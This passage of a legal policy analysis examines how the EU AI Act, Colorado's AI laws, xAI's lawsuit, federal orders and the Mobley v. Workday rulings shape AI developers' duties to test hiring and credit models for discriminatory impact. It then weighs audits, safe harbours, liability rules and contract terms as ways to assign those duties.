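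Monitoring real decisions is the hardest kind of testing. In hiring, for example, the developer would have to recognise that a batch of documents contained job applications, guess each applicant's race from their name, and find out who got an interview. Software could recognise the applications reasonably well, but guessing race from names is intrusive and prone to error, and the developer would depend on the employer for the interview results. A company that only published the model's weights can't see the documents or the decisions. Realistically, a developer can at most take reports from deployers that find a disparity, investigate them and warn other customers.

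### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains some version of all three duties, but it mostly places them on the company that supplies a system for a particular use. European law also prohibits indirect discrimination, its counterpart to disparate impact. A rejected applicant would sue under the national laws against indirect discrimination, and the AI Act gives her no separate claim for damages.

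The developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for regulators, including its evaluation results and any methods it used to detect bias in the training data. It must also give companies that build systems on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. The Act's list of what they must receive includes the model's acceptable uses and the origin of its training data, but not fairness test results. A developer that never compared scores between groups can say so and still comply.

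The Act also requires developers of the most powerful models, which it classifies as posing systemic risk, to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" (quoted by Zollo and colleagues). Systemic risks can include risks to fundamental rights, so this requirement could in principle cover discrimination. But the European Commission's 2025 code of practice requires signatories to assess four specific risks, which do not include biased hiring: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

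The EU AI Act treats systems intended for filtering job applications or assessing creditworthiness as high-risk. A private landlord's tenant screening isn't high-risk unless it involves a credit assessment. The provider, meaning the company that develops a high-risk system and puts it on the market under its own name, must examine its data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, test the system against metrics chosen in advance, and document how it measured discriminatory effects. The provider may use sensitive data such as ethnic origin where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. After the sale, the provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance, and deployers must monitor the system and report serious problems to the provider.

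These duties come much closer to requiring downstream testing than anything in American law. But the Act sets no maximum disparity, and the provider of a hiring tool can assess its own compliance without an outside auditor.

### When an employer becomes the provider

Under Article 25, a deployer that changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. If the recruiter in the résumé example worked in Germany and pasted applications into an ordinary chatbot, her employer would probably become the provider of a hiring system.

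| How the employer gets the model | Provider of the hiring system | What the developer owes |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiter uses a general chatbot | Probably the employer | Information, technical access and help, unless it clearly ruled out high-risk uses |
| Vendor builds a hiring tool on the model | Vendor | A written agreement on the information, access and help it will give the vendor |
| Developer sells its own hiring tool | Developer | All the provider's duties |

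This rule puts responsibility on the company that chose the use, which is sensible for a vendor but harsh on a small employer. A firm that wrote a three-sentence prompt about customer service would need a risk management system, technical documentation and an entry in an EU database. Many such firms will probably never realise they have become providers. The employer could argue that writing a prompt is ordinary use and does not change the system's purpose, but the Act expressly mentions both deployers and general-purpose systems.

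Like Colorado's new law, the exception for developers that rule out high-risk uses benefits them because of what their terms say, whether or not customers comply. A developer whose policy allows candidate screening with human review might itself be the provider, because a system's intended purpose depends partly on what its supplier says in instructions and promotional material.

A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation, unless the model poses systemic risk. It must still make a written agreement with a company that builds a high-risk system on the model, though it may not know that the company exists.

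Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that EU bodies reached a political agreement in May 2026 to delay parts of the EU AI Act. The agreement postponed the duties most relevant here by 16 months.

| Duties | Start date |
|---|---|
| Documentation for new general-purpose models | August 2, 2025; the Commission could enforce from August 2, 2026 |
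| Documentation for general-purpose models already on the market | August 2, 2027 |
| High-risk systems for hiring and credit | December 2, 2027, previously August 2, 2026 |

So there is no evidence yet of how well the rules on high-risk systems work.

### xAI's suit against Colorado

Colorado's 2024 Act, which the state has since replaced, came closest to imposing a similar duty in the United States. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued to block it on April 9, 2026. To bring the case, xAI had to show that the Act applied to it. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) therefore states that Grok is a "high-risk" system because customers rely on it for important decisions, and that personnel staff can use it to "screen and summarize resumes". It adds that xAI's consumer terms ban high-stakes automated decisions about jobs, credit and housing, while its business terms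 do not expressly ban them. An applicant who later sued xAI for negligence could quote these statements to show that the company foresaw Grok's use in hiring.

xAI's main argument is based on the First Amendment. It contends that its choices in training Grok are expressive, like those of a video game designer, and that a duty to prevent disparate impact would force it to change what Grok says. It also objects that the Act regulated outputs about jobs and loans but not protein folding, and exempted systems used to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". xAI concludes that Colorado was favouring one viewpoint.

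Colorado could reply that giving an applicant a score of 58 is part of a hiring decision and not much of a message. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court observed that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring can require an employer to take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only" without being a regulation of speech. Similarly, Duke Power would have been very unlikely to save its aptitude tests by arguing that the questions were expressive. A general-purpose model is a harder case, however. Retraining it to score résumés differently might also change its answers about history or politics, which makes the First Amendment argument stronger against a duty to retrain than against a duty to test.

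The complaint exaggerates what the Act required. xAI claims that taking reasonable care would always mean altering the training data, the model's internal workings or its fine-tuning, but one of its own examples is a change to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. The duty covered only risks from "intended and contracted uses", so xAI might have met it by banning some uses in its business contracts. The complaint also describes the Act as targeting "raw statistical imbalances", although the definition it quotes covers only unlawful impact. The word "unlawful" would probably have left room for a business necessity defence.

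xAI separately objects to having to describe its tests and precautions, since compelled statements of fact are still compelled speech. Courts have often allowed laws that require businesses to disclose uncontroversial facts about their products. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, report that a court refused to suspend California's law on disclosing training data while xAI challenged it, and that xAI had appealed. A list of training sources is more obviously factual than an account of how a company manages discrimination, so Colorado might have had a harder time defending its disclosure rules.

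The suit also claims that Colorado was regulating business in other states, because the Act applied whenever a decision affected even one Colorado resident. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs, even though nearly all the affected farms were elsewhere. xAI sells Grok in Colorado, so that ruling helps the state. But a rule covering a Colorado resident who applies to an Ohio employer reaches further than a rule about meat sold in California shops.

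### The Justice Department's equal-protection argument

On April 24, the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on xAI's side, under a provision of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) explains the Department's two claims, which both rely on the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. The first is that the Colorado Act compelled discrimination, because a company worried about liability for "statistics alone" would adjust its model until outcomes were equal across groups. In a competition for a fixed number of jobs, any gain for one group is a loss for another. The second is that the Act's exemption for diversity authorised intentional discrimination.

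The first claim is similar to the argument the Office of Legal Counsel later made in its June opinion, and the same reply applies. An employer that changes its prompt for everybody isn't choosing applicants by race, and measuring a disparity doesn't treat any applicant differently. The Department's argument is stronger if a developer retrains a model specifically to equalise results without checking whether the features it suppresses are relevant to the job.

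The claim about the exemption is stronger, at least if companies could have used it to favor applicants based on race. But a court could strike down the exemption and leave the duty of care in force. Barnes & Thornburg warns that success on the first claim could limit AI bias laws well beyond Colorado.

No court has ruled on either claim. Colorado, xAI and the Justice Department jointly asked for a pause, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026), and the court granted it on April 27. The order, as quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, bars the attorney general from acting on violations of the 2024 Act or its replacement that occur no later than 14 days after the court rules on xAI's "forthcoming motion" for an injunction.

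Lawyers disagree about when that motion is due. Davis Wright Tremaine counted 28 days from the signing of the replacement law, which made it due June 11. LawFuel counts from the end of the state's rulemaking. The order, as quoted in Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado’s AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026), refers to both rules and replacement legislation, so it supports either reading. The Colorado Attorney General's Office's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set a hearing on the draft rules for October 26, and Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that month that enforcement was still suspended.

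On LawFuel's reading, xAI has until January 28, 2027 to file if Colorado finishes its rules on December 31. The replacement law takes effect on January 1, so a developer that gives deployers no documentation in the law's first weeks may never face a penalty for that period. Much of xAI's original case no longer applies because the new law has neither the duty of care nor the diversity exemption, but the company could still challenge the required disclosures.

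### Federal pressure on state laws and "woke" AI

President Trump had already criticised Colorado's law in an executive order of December 11, 2025, which argued that the law might "force AI models to produce false results". The order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and told the Commerce Department to publish a list of those it considered burdensome by March 11, 2026. Cooper and colleagues noted in late April that the list had not appeared. In March the White House also asked Congress for a single national framework.

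An executive order can't override a state law on its own. That takes an act of Congress or a rule from an agency authorized by Congress, and Mills wrote in October that there was still no federal AI law. Colorado also had its own reasons to retreat, since its governor had expressed reservations about the 2024 Act on the day he signed it. In July, Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* on a federal proposal that singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed.

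A separate order from July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It applies only to federal purchases, but it could also affect the models other customers get, because developers usually sell the same model to everyone and losing government customers could be expensive. xAI, for example, has an agreement that makes Grok available across federal agencies.

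The order is unlikely to discourage every fairness adjustment. It lists discrimination by race or sex among the faults to be kept out of models, so a developer that found its model favouring Black applicants' names by three points could remove the preference and cite the order in support. The risk is greater for a developer that gives less weight to work history to narrow a gap between groups. An official could call that ideological manipulation, even if work history turned out to be a poor predictor. There is little public evidence on whether developers have cut back on fairness adjustments, and they would have no reason to announce it.

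### Workday's private bias tests

On May 29, 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused requests by the applicants in *Mobley v. Workday* to see Workday's bias tests and its customers' data on applicants. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) describes her reasons.

Judge Beeler found that attorney-client privilege protected the tests because Workday had said that its lawyers selected the data, that the tests were for legal advice rather than business, and that it had not given the data to a regulator. The applicants pointed out that Workday had publicised its testing in an "AI Fact Sheet", but she answered that mentioning the existence of the tests outside the lawsuit did not waive the privilege. A vendor can therefore reassure customers that it tests for bias and still withhold unfavourable results from people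 it may have harmed.

The ruling on customers' data is just as important for developers. Workday hosts the applications, and its contract allows it to hand over a customer's data under a court order. Judge Beeler held that this did not give Workday legal control of the data, because it had no right to obtain the data from customers on demand. Some customers subpoenaed by the applicants told them to ask Workday instead. The judge encouraged the parties to agree on a solution.

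If Workday lacks control of applications on its own platform, a court is unlikely to find that a developer controls the outcomes of decisions employers make elsewhere. A law requiring developers to monitor for disparate impact would have to give them a right to information about those outcomes, or require deployers to supply it.

Judge Beeler ordered Workday to produce its workforce reports and its documents for federal contract compliance. Workday uses the same AI tools in its own hiring, so these records might show whether it knew of possible disparities. In December the EEOC voted to end workforce reports, which will eventually deprive applicants in similar cases of that evidence.

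### When testing pays

Fear of liability can make a company test, avoid testing or hide the results, depending on what it expects to find. Suppose a vendor thinks there is a one-in-five chance that its tool has an unlawful disparity. If the tool has one and the vendor never tests, applicants have a 10% chance of winning $5 million. A test costs $20,000 and a repair costs $100,000, but some disparities can't be repaired. If a court sees that a test found a disparity and the vendor didn't fix it, the applicants' chance of winning rises to 50%.

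| Vendor's choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| No test | 0.2 × 0.1 × $5 million = $100,000 |
| Test, and repair any disparity | $20,000 + 0.2 × $100,000 = $40,000 |
| Test, no repair possible, applicants get the results | $20,000 + 0.2 × 0.5 × $5 million = $520,000 |
| Test, no repair possible, results stay privileged | $20,000 + 0.2 × 0.1 × $5 million = $120,000 |

If applicants can obtain the results, testing saves the vendor money only when it is at least 87.5% confident that it could repair a disparity. If the results are privileged, it needs to be only 25% confident. Privilege therefore encourages testing, at least with these numbers, but it also leaves applicants with a poor chance of proving their case when the vendor finds a disparity and keeps selling the tool.

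Lenders' experience supports part of this. One lawyer told Black and colleagues that testing without a legal mandate could increase a firm's legal risk. Another interviewee said that without the risk from fair lending law, "we wouldn't even do this review". Lenders worried more about regulators' examinations than about private lawsuits.

Lenders also limited what they did with their results because they feared disparate treatment claims. Many firms withheld data on race from the people building their models, and some didn't show them the results of the bias tests. One engineer said developers were told to change a model without learning what was wrong with it. Another firm limited how often its developers could run an automatic bias check, in case they used repeated runs to work out applicants' race. The interviewees were willing to discuss their work, so conditions at other lenders may be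 worse.

### Mandatory audits

A law could require developers to test for discrimination and publish the results. Developers could then no longer avoid learning about discrimination by choosing not to test. The results would also be harder to withhold, since Judge Beeler relied on the fact that Workday had tested to get legal advice and had not given the results to a regulator. Companies could still run extra tests through their lawyers, but not the required one.

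Nobody knows which test to require of developers. Zollo and colleagues warn of "d-hacking", in which a company finds, perhaps unintentionally, a test that its system passes even though the system discriminates in use. They argue that better methods of measuring bias have to come before detailed rules. Fair lending offers a partial answer. Lenders never had a precise standard either, but almost all of those in Black and colleagues' study tested their models because examiners expected it. But they tested mostly for race and sex because regulators seemed satisfied with that, even though the law also protects other groups.

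Audits would burden small developers most. A $50,000 audit is trivial for OpenAI, but it could exceed the budget of a university group that gives its model away. Other people may also publish hundreds of retrained versions of that model, and the group would have to decide whether each one needed another audit. Exempting small developers would help, but a small developer's model can still be used to screen applicants at thousands of companies. It seems better to require the full audit from whoever sells or uses a hiring system, and only a basic set of paired tests from the developers of widely used models.

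### A safe harbour for testing

Instead of requiring tests, a legislature could protect companies that run them. The protection might be a defence to liability, a lower penalty or a rule that keeps the test results out of court. According to Goodwin, Colorado's 2024 Act would have let deployers demonstrate reasonable care by following a recognised risk management framework. This approach suits small developers because they could use a free standard test and would face no penalty for skipping it.

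Since 1996, Congress has let lenders keep the results of certain self-tests privileged, but only if they take appropriate action to correct any likely violation. The test must also produce information that is not already in the lender's files. A paired test with invented borrowers would probably qualify, but a statistical review of real loans would not. The privilege belongs to creditors, so developers could not rely on it unless Congress extended it to them.

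Civil rights groups would have good reason to oppose a broader version of this protection. If passing a test were a complete defence, companies would choose the easiest test, and an applicant with strong evidence of a disparity would lose her claim because changing the names in a test had not changed the model's output. Protecting only companies that correct the problems they find, as the lending rule does, avoids the worst of this. A legislature could also reduce penalties for companies that had tested their models, while leaving applicants' compensation unchanged.

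### Liability by control

Another approach is to make each company liable for what it controls. The employer would be liable for the prompt and the cut-off, and the developer for the training, so each would have a reason to test its own part. Goodwin thinks Colorado's new law will have some of this effect, because it divides liability by fault and voids clauses that shift a company's own liability to another. Goodwin expects developers and deployers to keep doing much of the testing that the legislature stopped requiring.

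Responsibility is hard to divide when a disparity may come from the combination of the developer's model and the employer's prompt. Suppose the gap between groups A and B is 9 points with the original model and prompt, 4 points if the employer changes only the prompt, 4 points if the developer changes only the model, and 3 points if both change. If the employer acts first, its change removes 5 points and the developer's removes 1. If the developer acts first, those figures are reversed. A court could split the responsibility equally, but even that would require expensive expert evidence.

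Developers can also reduce their liability by giving up control, or appearing to. A company that publishes its model's weights cannot recall them, so holding it liable for every later use would be unfair. But if the law exempted all open-weight models, a large developer could escape liability by publishing the weights of a model it promotes for hiring. Liability should depend at least partly on how the developer promoted the model and on whether it knew of a defect when releasing it.

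### Duties fixed by contract

Developers and deployers could settle most of this by contract. The contract can specify how long a model version stays available, how much notice the developer gives before a change, what test results it shares, and how the two will investigate a complaint. It can be far more precise than a statute, and it suits a bank that knows what its examiners will ask for. A small developer can also agree to help one customer without taking on duties to everyone.

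But the companies that most need such terms are the least able to negotiate them. An employer that spends $400 a year on a model will accept whatever terms the developer offers, and the applicants it rejects have no say in the contract. Contracts work even less well for open-weight models, since the publisher and the user may have no contact beyond a standard licence.

A legislature could fix this by setting minimum terms, as the EU has begun to do by requiring written agreements. For a developer that sells access to a model, the terms might include notice of changes, temporary access to old versions and a basic test kit. A developer that publishes its weights could meet most of these terms by posting the kit and a description of known problems alongside the files.
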